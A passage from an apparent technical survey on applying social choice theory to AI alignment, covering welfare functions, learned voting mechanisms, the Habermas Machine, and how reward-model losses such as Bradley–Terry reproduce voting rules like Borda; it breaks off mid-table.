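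Prioritarians, of whom Derek Parfit is the best known, hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Any positive, finite α fits this view. Prioritarians do not value equality in itself, so they never favor making some people worse off when nobody gains.

Choosing α is difficult, but a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun helps. Okun imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much could leak before the transfer was no longer worthwhile. For a small transfer from someone with 10 to someone with 2, at least 45% must arrive if α = 0.5, 20% if α = 1 and 4% if α = 2. People can discuss these percentages without knowing calculus, although they are unlikely to agree on one.

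Amartya Sen objected to all these formulas because utilities are their only input, an assumption he called welfarism. In one of his examples, a tax that moves money from a rich person to a poor one has the same effects on utility as a miserable policeman torturing a cheerful dreamer, who remains the happier of the two. Any function of utilities must give both changes the same value, whatever its α. Sen also pointed out that people who have lived with deprivation often learn to want little, so their ratings understate what they lack.

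A defender of maximizing total utility can include the wrong of torture in the utilities, but then they no longer measure how well people's lives go. It is simpler to leave rights out of the sum and enforce them as constraints, as with minimum guarantees.

### Training networks on welfare functions

In 2021, Anil and Bao trained three kinds of network to maximise welfare from rankings alone. All three ignore the order of the ballots. DeepSets, described in the first section, encodes each ballot separately and then pools the results. A Graph Isomorphism Network links every ballot to every other and passes information along the links. A Set Transformer does something similar with attention, the operation chatbots rely on. Anil and Bao compared these with an ordinary network that lacks built-in anonymity. All four networks had about 10 million parameters.

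The training elections had between 2 and 99 voters and up to 29 candidates. Anil and Bao drew the utilities, which have the same total for every voter, from three Dirichlet distributions. One gave polarised voters who mostly care about a single candidate, another gave indecisive voters who value the candidates about equally, and a third made all combinations of utilities equally likely.

For the utilitarian target, the best network picked the right candidate in 68–70% of elections, depending on the distribution, compared with 50–61% for the Borda count and 39–47% for plurality. For a target that also rewards equality, the best network reached 57–68%, compared with 51–58% for Borda. The ordinary network was within three percentage points of the best network in every case.

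For the utilitarian target, the rule with the highest average welfare is known from theory. It scores each position in the ranking by the average utility of the candidates whom voters put there. This rule picked the right candidate in 65–67% of elections, slightly less often than the networks did, because it maximizes average welfare rather than the number of correct picks.

The winner under this rule can also depend on the assumed distribution of utilities, which is chosen without asking voters how strongly they feel. With three candidates and all combinations of utilities equally likely, the average utilities are 11/18 for a first place, 5/18 for a second and 2/18 for a third. On the scale from the first section, where a first place earns 2 points and a third place none, a second place is then worth 0.67. In the 55–45 example, B needs a second place to be worth only 0.36, so B wins. If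 we instead assume that voters are extremely polarised, a second place is worth almost nothing and A wins.

Anil and Bao write the equality target as the sum of utilities plus λ times the sum of everyone's distance above the worst-off person, and describe the second term as a penalty that promotes equality. These distances are never negative, so the term is a penalty only if λ is negative. The paper gives no value for λ. Anyone who reuses the target with a positive λ, as is customary, would train a network to favour inequality.

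In the example, A scores 640 + 440λ and B scores 615 + 315λ, so B wins when λ is below −0.2. At λ = −1 the formula is 100 times the lowest utility, which is maximin again. Below −1, a gain for anyone but the worst-off lowers the score, and below about −3.2 the formula elects C, although everyone prefers B. Two checks catch both mistakes. The score should not fall when one well-off person's utility rises, and it should not rise when a point of utility moves from a badly-off person to a well-off one.

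Anil and Bao also tested their networks on real rankings, of sushi and films among other things, but measured only how well the networks copied existing voting rules. Rankings don't contain the voters' true utilities, so they can't show whether a network picked the option with the highest welfare. The welfare results therefore apply only to simulated voters, and Anil and Bao warned against relying on the networks before someone had studied their worst cases.

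Some designers use objectives outside the family. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the AI Economist, which set taxes for simulated workers who gathered materials and built houses. Its objective was total income multiplied by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. The system chose marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept such a policy. The objective had no term penalizing high rates on low earners, who could still come out ahead because the system returned the revenue in equal shares.

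### Optimising for votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) proposed letting people's votes determine the objective. They wrote that this relieves researchers "of the burden of choosing a domain-specific objective".

Koster and colleagues had participants play an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a mechanism shared it out. An equal split tempts people to keep their own coins while sharing in what others contribute. Paying people in proportion to what they put in removes that temptation but preserves the initial inequality. A third policy, which the researchers call liberal egalitarian, pays people according to the fraction of their coins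 that they contribute.

Because training against live players would have taken too long, the researchers trained networks on earlier games to imitate human players. They then trained a mechanism to win these virtual players' votes against the liberal egalitarian policy. Like that policy, the mechanism pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

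New human participants played ten rounds under the learned mechanism and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned mechanism won 66.2% of votes against the equal split, 60.8% against proportional payment and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian policy. When the three poorer players had only 2 coins each, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian policy, which is not reliably different from a tie. It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

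A further experiment replaced the imitations of human players with simulated players who only maximise their own return. When endowments were unequal, the mechanism trained on these simulated players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the fund shrank for everyone. Of the human participants who tried both mechanisms, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitated humans.

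The vote objective contains a welfare function that gives more weight to poorer players and swing voters. Gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no vote, so Koster and colleagues gave each virtual player a probability of voting for the mechanism. They computed this probability with an S-shaped function of the player's payouts under the two mechanisms, each divided by the player's endowment. Because of this division, an extra coin moves the vote of a player who started with 2 coins five times as far as that of a player who started with 10. The S-shape, with the slope they used, makes a small gain count about 17 times as much for an undecided player as for one who already leans towards either mechanism by three units.

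Koster and colleagues chose the formula because payouts relative to endowments best predicted real votes in pilot games. A wide range of slopes also led to similar mechanisms. The formula is therefore an empirical finding about how people vote. But choosing to maximise the number of votes, which gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one, is a value judgement.

They acknowledge the risk of a tyranny of the majority and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. In their game, the poor always outnumbered the rich when endowments were unequal, so the problem was less severe than it would be if three rich players could outvote one poor one. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, write in their review that whoever trains such a system must decide which groups to sample and which welfare function to use.

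Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the word "democratic" and describe the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning. In their view, democracy also needs leadership, organised groups and deliberation in which people can change their minds, and a system that collects fixed preferences cannot accommodate these. They object to the name and to what people might build on it, but their objection does not undermine the experimental results. Koster and colleagues say that they do not propose government by AI.

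The original mechanism trained against a single rival that the researchers had selected. A follow-up method, HCMD-zero, removes that choice. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, it starts with a random mechanism, which people play twice before voting between the two games. It then trains a mechanism to win more of those votes and repeats the process with new people. After about seven rounds, the resulting mechanism was more popular than strong policies designed by humans. The researchers still count each vote equally and decide whom to recruit.

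### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to written opinions. Its system, the Habermas Machine, drafts a statement that a small group, usually of five, can endorse. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

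Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that elects a Condorcet winner if there is one and is not affected by near-copies of a candidate. It repeats the process to produce several statements, which the participants rank themselves. They then critique the winner, the system drafts revised statements, and they rank again.

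Bakker and others built an earlier version in 2022 that used welfare functions instead, ranging from the utilitarian sum to one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the Habermas Machine, defends rankings on the grounds that they need no common unit of utility and give people less to gain by exaggerating. However, a system that uses only rankings takes no account of how strongly people hold their preferences, so the Schulze method elects A in the 55–45 example.

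A compromise can win only if the drafting model proposes one that most people like. According to the essay, Tessler and colleagues prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure that the drafts varied. The essay also notes that the ranking model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence even though the count treats everyone equally.

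In the main comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

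Participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one in 64–68% of cases. In a separate experiment, participants ranked statements that took account of their critiques above statements that did not.

Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence by placing every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, using a program that turns text into numbers. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The measure is rough, since a person's place on the line explains only about 41% of the variation in people's ratings of their own position.

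Participants also moved towards agreement. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Seeing each other's opinions does not by itself explain this change, because groups whose members rated one another's opinions without a mediator came no closer to agreement. The majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority.

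A repeat of the study included 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The data date from 2023 and the language model, Chinchilla, from 2022, so the results do not measure what a current model could do.

Critics and defenders of the Habermas Machine agree on some of its gaps. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart, which protects them from social pressure but gives them no chance to build trust. It also doesn't check facts. The later essay adds that people might misreport their opinions to steer the result once real decisions depend on it.

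The essay warns that optimising for endorsement in larger groups might produce short, bland statements. It proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But organisers would have to decide who sits with whom, and as with electoral districts, a minority spread thinly across the tables may drop out at the first stage while a concentrated one survives.

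### Whether endorsement is a neutral objective

The argument for neutrality is that endorsement lets the people affected apply their own values. Some may endorse a policy because it raises total welfare and others because it protects the poor, and the designer need not side with either. Endorsement also requires no common unit of utility. This is a real advantage over having a researcher set α alone.

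But the result depends on what counts as endorsement. If the 100 people vote between A and B, A wins by 55 to 45. If they may endorse every option they value at 3 or more, B has all 100 endorsements and A has 55. If the threshold is 5, A leads again with 55, and B and C have 45 each. The wording of the question can change the threshold. Tessler and colleagues asked whether people personally agreed with a statement. The later essay suggests that participants might also accept a statement because the process was fair, without agreeing with it.

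Even when the meaning of an endorsement is fixed, someone has to choose how to combine the endorsements. Koster and colleagues had people play one more game under a mechanism drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the vote shares, so that nobody could gain by voting insincerely. In the example, the same draw would select A with probability 0.55. The Nash function gives the same probability if each person's preferred option is worth 1 and the other 0. A winner-takes-all count would select A with certainty. Combining votes therefore involves the same choice between sharing and winning outright that separated the welfare functions.

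Endorsement can also rise because people's positions change. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants moved towards the position of their group. Deliberation is meant to have this effect when people learn something, but an optimiser receives the same reward if they merely give in. To tell these cases apart, a designer would need to ask the participants again later, or ask others who never saw the statement.

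Endorsement is therefore one more substantive objective. It measures how many people accept a result rather than how much each person gains or loses from it. That may be appropriate when a neighbourhood association is choosing the wording of a letter, but it works badly when a few people have far more to lose than the rest. Whether endorsement also gives a result authority over people who voted against it is a separate question, covered in a later section. A designer who trains on votes can still calculate the sum of utilities, the Nash score and the lowest utility for the winner and the runner-up, as far as the data allow.

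## Choosing a loss for people's comparisons

Chatbot developers mostly have comparisons between pairs of answers, and rarely have ratings from everyone or votes on a finished policy. They use a loss to fit a score for each answer from these comparisons. Statisticians devised the usual one, the Bradley–Terry loss, to estimate a single underlying quality from noisy judgements. But when the people making the comparisons want different things, the loss also determines whose preferences prevail.

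### Why the Bradley–Terry loss reproduces the Borda count

Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the share of people who pick option *x* over option *y*, and let *r*(*x*) be the score of *x*. The loss for this pair is

−*p*(*x*, *y*) log σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) − *p*(*y*, *x*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*)).

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choices people made. As *r*(*x*) increases, the loss changes at the rate σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) − *p*(*x*, *y*), which is the predicted share of people who pick *x* over *y* minus the actual share.

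Suppose that every pair appears equally often in the data and that the optimiser can set each option's score freely. At the minimum of the total loss, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference, so the rates for each option must add up to zero. This is the first-order condition. For every option *x*,

sum over *y* of σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) = sum over *y* of *p*(*x*, *y*).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of *x* divided by the number of people, because each person gives *x* one Borda point for every option they rank below it. The left-hand side is larger for options with higher scores. This is because, if *x* has a higher score than *z*, the model predicts that *x* does better than *z* against every other option and beats *z* more than half the time. Since the two sides are equal, the option with the higher score also has the higher Borda count.

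Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their proof also covers a loss with a regulariser, a term that pulls the scores towards zero. Without a regulariser, an option that never loses has no best score, because raising its score always lowers the loss. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that the match with Borda is still the standard account.

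In the 55–45 example, the Borda counts per person are 1.45 for B, 1.10 for A and 0.45 for C. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 0. The condition then gives scores of about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

| Pair | People who pick the first option | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about every pair by 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each option. It predicts that most people will pick B over A, although most people pick A. If we remove C, the model can fit the one remaining pair exactly, with A ahead of B by 0.20. Including C therefore reverses the order of A and B, even though all 100 people rank C below B. B's unanimous win over C raises B's score, and because the model uses that same score to compare B with A, B rises relative to A as well.

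A also has the higher total utility on the original ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore puts B first even though both the majority and the utilitarian sum favour A. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a similar case to prove that the loss can rank options differently from average utility even when a majority agrees with average utility on every pair. They also found that the loss does order options by average utility when people's departures from the average behave like random noise, independent across options and with the same distribution for each.

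The condition fails when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise American college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little reading but may leave others unable to afford college. A Borda count records how many rivals an answer beats in each person's ranking, but not how much the answer matters to that person. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this insensitivity can also be a safeguard, because it would be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

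Both assumptions in the derivation matter. The order can change if some options appear in more comparisons than others, as the section on collecting preferences showed. Real reward models also compute scores from features of the text instead of setting each one freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that such restrictions can lead to violations of even the Pareto condition, which the Borda count always meets. A later section covers those failures.

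### Losses meant to copy other voting rules

If one loss amounts to one voting rule, a designer might get a different rule by changing the loss. *Differential Voting*, by Zhiyu An, Duaa Nakshbandi and Wan Du, proposes this for two rules. The Copeland rule counts head-to-head victories. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Both rules jump from one result to another, so the paper replaces them with smooth versions. Let Δ be the score of the option a person picked minus the score of the one they rejected. For each comparison,

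soft Kemeny loss = σ(−Δ/τ)

soft Copeland loss = −tanh(*k*(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2)Δ².

The function tanh is S-shaped, with values between −1 and 1. The designer sets τ and *k*, which control how abruptly the curves rise, and λ, the strength of a regulariser.

The soft Kemeny loss is close to 1 when the scores contradict a person's pick and close to 0 when they agree with it, so adding it up over many picks roughly counts contradictions. The Bradley–Terry loss instead keeps growing as a contradiction gets worse. The paper proves that, as τ shrinks towards zero, the scores that minimise the soft Kemeny loss approach a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking the model can represent. In the 55–45 example, Kemeny puts A first because the ranking A over B over C contradicts 90 comparisons, while B over A over C contradicts 100 and B over C over A contradicts 110.

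The two Copeland theorems are weaker than their name suggests, because neither establishes which scores minimise the loss over all pairs together. One shows that, for a single pair in isolation, the best score difference favours the majority's choice. The Bradley–Terry loss also has this property, as acknowledged in the paper. The other theorem starts from an existing reward model and shows that, in the limit, the tanh terms count each option's wins minus its losses. But the model's own scores determine those wins and losses, so the theorem would hold even if the scores were random.

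The margin of a pair is the share of people who pick the winner minus the share who pick the loser, so a 55–45 split has a margin of 0.10. When we add up the loss over individual picks, opposing picks partly cancel, which leaves the pair's tanh term multiplied by its margin. Copeland, by contrast, ignores margins and counts a one-vote victory as much as a landslide. If λ is tiny, the scores spread out until the tanh terms level off. The loss is then lowest for the ranking that agrees with the largest total of majority margins, which is Kemeny's objective. If λ is large, the scores stay near zero, where tanh is almost linear, and the order is Borda's.

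An electorate in which these rules disagree makes the difference visible. It has 100 people and five options.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 46 | Q, R and S over T over P |
| 46 | T over P over Q, R and S |
| 5 | P over Q, R and S over T |
| 3 | T over Q, R and S over P |

Of 100 people, 51 prefer Q to R, 51 prefer R to S, and 51 prefer S to Q. P beats each of these three by 51 to 49, and Q, R and S each beat T by the same margin. But T beats P by 95 to 5.

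Copeland elects P, with three wins. Q, R and S have two each and T has one. Borda puts T first with 242 points and P last with 158. Any ranking with P above T contradicts at least 538 of the 1,000 comparisons, while the best rankings with T above P contradict 454. So every Kemeny ranking puts T above P, and none puts P first.

No setting of the soft Copeland loss can elect P here either. Suppose a set of scores puts P above T, and the two scores are exchanged. The regulariser stays the same, because the set of gaps between scores doesn't change. The loss on the pair P and T falls by 1.80*t*, where *t* is the value of the tanh term at the gap between them. The loss on the six pairs that link P or T with Q, R or S rises by at most 0.24*t* in total. The exchange therefore always lowers the total loss, so the best scores have T above P for every value of τ, *k* and λ. The soft Copeland loss ranges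 from Borda at one extreme to Kemeny at the other, but no setting matches Copeland in this electorate.

The experiments in *Differential Voting* do not conflict with this. They use simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, with one free score per option. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, but became erratic near ties. Copeland and Kemeny both elect the Condorcet winner when one exists, so success in those cases cannot show which of the two rules the loss follows. When the simulation mixed several groups with different utilities, the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to elect the Condorcet winner and soft Kemeny always elected it, as expected from theory.

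It is harder to explain why the Bradley–Terry scores stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the simulated preferences came from a single utility scale. In that case, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all give the same order if the chance of picking an option rises with its lead in utility, so the distance may come from the optimisation rather than the voting rule. The paper's summary of axioms also needs correcting. It lists soft Kemeny as always electing a Condorcet winner if there is one, but not always electing an option that more than half of people rank first. Such an option beats all others head to head, so it is always a Condorcet winner.

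In their review, An and Du suggest that designers could move between ideals by mixing such losses with chosen weights, which remains possible if they know which rule each loss implements. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) worked out a simpler way to get Copeland in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Several people judge each pair, and the designer keeps only the majority's verdict, discards the margin, and fits the scores with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Every pair then counts as one win and one loss, so the Borda count of the data is the number of head-to-head victories, which is the Copeland score. With this method, P comes first in the electorate above, and A comes first in the 55–45 example.

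### The defence from single labels

Xiao and colleagues use the same observation to defend standard practice. They note that reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked well, although in theory it violates nearly every majority axiom. They suggest this is because developers usually collect only one opinion on each comparison, since a second would double the cost of annotation. The data for each pair are then already a plain win or loss. If some answer won all its comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks it first.

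However, the answer that wins all its recorded comparisons may not be the one a majority prefers. Suppose we pick a person at random from the 100 separately for each of the three pairs. B always beats C. B also beats A with probability 45%, which makes B the Condorcet winner in the data. A beats both rivals with probability of about 30%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and all three options get the same score. So A, which a majority prefers to either alternative, comes first in fewer than a third of such datasets. If one person answered all three questions, the data would record that person's ranking, and A would come first 55% of the time.

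The theorem also treats each prompt separately, whereas a reward model learns from many prompts at once. If the model treats a thousand similar prompts alike, it effectively has a thousand labels for the same kind of choice, split roughly 55–45 like the population. The conditions for the Borda result then hold again. Xiao and colleagues do not rely much on their defence either. They call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and warn that it could disappear once developers can afford more labels per pair.

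They also question whether a chatbot should look for a winner at all. If three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, a chatbot that always gives the first answer ignores two of the five. They propose that it give the first answer 60% of the time, and that with more options it match all the pairwise splits whenever one set of probabilities can do so. Bradley–Terry scores satisfy this if the chatbot picks each answer with probability proportional to e raised to its score. In the 55–45 example, no set of probabilities can match all the splits, and the same formula gives B 55%, A 33% and C 12%, even though nobody prefers C to B.

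### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A rule that chooses probabilities can also handle cycles, which a single score per option cannot represent. Cycles may be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three labellers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. There can still be a Condorcet winner if the cycle is among the other answers.

Germain Kreweras proposed such a rule in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities *p* over the options such that, for any other set *q*,

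sum over *x* and *y* of *p*(*x*) × *m*(*x*, *y*) × *q*(*y*) ≥ 0,

where *m*(*x*, *y*) is the share of people who prefer *x* to *y* minus the share who prefer *y* to *x*. One can think of two players who each draw an option. Whoever's option more people prefer wins the margin from the other. A player who uses a maximal lottery does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and game theory guarantees that such a lottery always exists.

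A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner if there is one, so in the 55–45 example it selects A for certain. In a symmetrical cycle of three, each option gets a third. In the electorate with five options, Q, R and S get about 32% each, while P and T get about 2% each. P is rarely drawn, even though it has the most victories, because it loses so heavily to T.

Exact copies of an option also don't affect the rule, though they do affect the Bradley–Terry loss. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) adds that a lottery that is maximal for each of two raters is also maximal for them together. It cautions that a regulariser can change which of these properties hold.

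A chatbot has too many possible answers to list, but it can approach a maximal lottery by playing against an opponent. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, developers train a chatbot to give answers that people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival chatbot. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash welfare function of the previous section.) Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that the solution is a maximal lottery, as long as people who are indifferent pick at random.

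They also tried it on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, which had to name a favourite colour. In the simulated population, a version of our example, 60% of people preferred blue to red to green, and 40% preferred red to green to blue. After training on 2,048 comparisons with a standard reward model, the language model almost always answered red. When the researchers removed green, it switched to blue. A version they trained by self-play, as in Nash learning, answered blue both times. With cyclic preferences, the self-play version chose each colour about a third of the time, while the standard method settled on one arbitrary colour.

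In a setting with three one-word answers, the experiment confirms that the two training methods carry out the voting rules that theory assigns to them. It does not show whether users are better served. A maximal lottery randomises only when majorities conflict, so the 45 people in our example would get their last choice every time, as they would under a simple majority vote. Nash learning also does not generally reproduce the split in people's preferences, according to work that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reviews. A designer who wants minorities to get their preferred answer some of the time has to make that a separate requirement.

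### How much welfare a loss can waste

The rules so far differ in which majorities they respect. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead compares training methods by average utility. It defines a method's distortion as the best average utility any chatbot could achieve, divided by the average utility of the chatbot the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 4 means users may get only a quarter of the best possible average utility.

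In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the user picks *x* over *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). The number β measures how consistently people pick the option they value more. The table gives the bounds for large β and unlimited data. The right-hand column is for the case where training may move the chatbot only a limited distance from the pre-trained model, as developers usually require.

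| Method | No limit on change | Limited change |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |

Part of the waste is unavoidable because a strong preference looks much like a moderate one in the data. For example, suppose β = 5 and 9.2% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 90.8% value the special option at 0 and the others at 0.04. When the special option is compared with another, the minority picks it 99% of the time, while the majority picks the other option only 55% of the time. Every comparison in the pooled data splits 50–50, so no method can identify the special option from the data. Yet the special option's average utility is 0.092, about two and a half times that of the others.

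Randomness in people's choices helps here. People waver more when they care less, so how often they choose each option carries some information about the strength of their preferences. If they always picked the option they valued more, however small the difference, the Borda count would have no finite bound.

Nash learning reaches the lowest possible distortion because it trains the chatbot against an opponent that may use any chatbot within the permitted distance, including the one with the highest average utility. The trained chatbot must therefore win at least half of its comparisons with that one. A reward model gives no such guarantee. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which one answer appears in nearly every comparison, but the pre-trained chatbot almost never gives it. Training cannot make that answer common, so the choice is between two others. The data rarely compare these two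 directly, and their scores depend on how each did against the frequent answer. A tiny minority that loves one of them can raise its score above the other's, even if the other has far higher average utility.

This failure requires a mismatch between the answers in the data and the answers the chatbot tends to give. Developers often draw the pairs from the chatbot they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how far the distortion can exceed the lower bound of about β in that case. The mismatch matters more when developers reuse comparisons of other models' answers. It also matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between two anonymous chatbots. At the time of the study, Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often than others. Under some uneven schedules of this kind, the distortion has no upper limit.

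These are worst cases, and typical losses may be small. In the 55–45 example, choosing B over A lowers total utility by about 4%. The comparison of methods also depends on accepting average utility as the goal and measuring everyone's utility in a common unit. By giving everyone the same β, the model assumes that a person who chooses more consistently cares more. The section on scales gives reasons to doubt this assumption. A designer who rejects it can still use the bounds as a warning about mismatched data, but not as proof that Nash learning serves people better.

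### When a loss is only statistics

A statistician may object that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is estimation rather than voting. It is a form of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed data most probable. On this view, the developer is estimating a quantity, much as an astronomer estimates a star's position by averaging several measurements.

For some questions the objection is correct. Condorcet considered groups that try to find out a fact. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people the figure is above 99.9%. Peyton Young extended the idea to rankings in 1988, assuming that one true ranking exists and that people judge each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, Kemeny's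 ranking is the most likely to be true. But if people are only slightly better than chance, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be the best.

Under these assumptions, choosing between Borda and Kemeny is an empirical question about how people make mistakes. The assumptions fit comparisons of two summaries by factual accuracy, or of two programs by whether they run. A developer can check some of the answers and keep the loss that recovers the truth most often. Disagreement among the annotators is then error, so the loss can average it away without harming anyone.

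When interests conflict, however, there is no true ranking for the loss to estimate. In the Pell Grant example, the high-income and low-income applicants are both right about which answers help them. Minimizing the loss instead estimates the utility of what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user. In the 55–45 example, this user picks B over A 63% of the time, although 55 of the real people never do and the other 45 always do. More data would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't describe a real person. Ge and colleagues therefore argue that learning a reward function is a problem of aggregating preferences and belongs largely to social choice theory.

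A statistician could rightly say that the model wrongly assumed a single user and that estimating each group's preferences would be better. But a developer who knows exactly what the 55 and the 45 want must still choose between A and B, unless each group can have its own chatbot. Aiming for average utility doesn't turn this back into a statistical problem, because pooled comparisons generally don't reveal the average, as the section on collecting preferences explained.

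So the developer needs to know whether the data reflect wavering or settled disagreement, and a poor fit is one sign. For 100 people, chance alone would move an observed share by about 5 percentage points, so errors of 18 points on every pair suggest that no single scale of quality lies behind the answers. A good fit doesn't show that such a scale exists, because with only two options the model always fits perfectly. Asking the same people twice, as in the section on collecting preferences, separates wavering from settled disagreement more directly.

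Siththaranjan and colleagues took another approach, replacing the single score for each answer with a range of possible scores. They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on all of them has no information about which standard each annotator was using. When the researchers trained on one kind of comparison at a time, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but it explained only 53% when they trained on both kinds together. The drop revealed that the annotators had applied different standards, without needing labels for them.

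The standards conflicted most over jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of such prompts when trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, 4% when trained on harmlessness comparisons alone, and 25% when trained on both. The 25% resulted from the loss and the numbers of comparisons of each kind, not from anyone's decision. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores, the best version scored the harmful answer higher for only 13% of the prompts, and was about two percentage points less accurate about helpfulness than the standard model. The reward models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, but any developer who pools comparisons made for different purposes must also choose how to weigh them.

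## Writing principles in and testing that they hold

When people's preferences conflict, a loss trades some off against others. A designer may want to exempt certain principles from that trade, such as a minimum for a minority, equal treatment of voters, or an assurance that nobody gains by lying. The designer can build the network so that no setting of its parameters violates the principle, impose a hard constraint, or add a penalty. The last two produced different winners in the first section. A penalty is usually the easiest to use.

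### The price of a floor

Suppose the rule in the 55–45 example is again a lottery that picks A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Each of the 45 expects 10 − 8*p* points, and the average over all 100 people is 6.15 + 0.25*p*. If the objective is average utility, the optimiser sets *p* to 1 and the 45 get 2 points each. The designer now adds the principle that each of the 45 must expect at least 4 points.

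As a hard constraint, this means that 10 − 8*p* must be at least 4, so *p* can be at most 0.75. The optimiser stops there, and average utility is 6.34 instead of 6.40. Raising the floor by another point would lower *p* by 1/8 and average utility by 0.25/8, or about 0.031. Economists call this loss in average utility per point of floor the shadow price of the constraint.

The designer can get the same result from the architecture by having the last layer multiply the network's output, which lies between 0 and 1, by 0.75. Training then cannot break the floor. But 0.75 is the right cap only for these ratings. If the 45 valued B at 8 instead of 10, the cap would have to be two-thirds, so a network for many profiles needs a layer that calculates the cap from each profile. An and Du describe layers of this kind, which solve a small optimisation problem inside the network to keep a decision within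 a budget.

A linear penalty subtracts a weight times the shortfall, which is the number of points by which the 45 fall below 4. Above *p* = 0.75, raising *p* by 0.01 adds 0.0025 to the average and 0.08 to the shortfall. If the weight is below 0.031, the gain exceeds the added penalty all the way to *p* = 1, so the principle changes nothing. If the weight is above 0.031, the optimiser stops exactly at the floor. A quadratic penalty, which subtracts the weight times the square of the shortfall, gives a different result.

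| Method | Probability of A | Expected by each of the 45 | Shortfall | Average utility |
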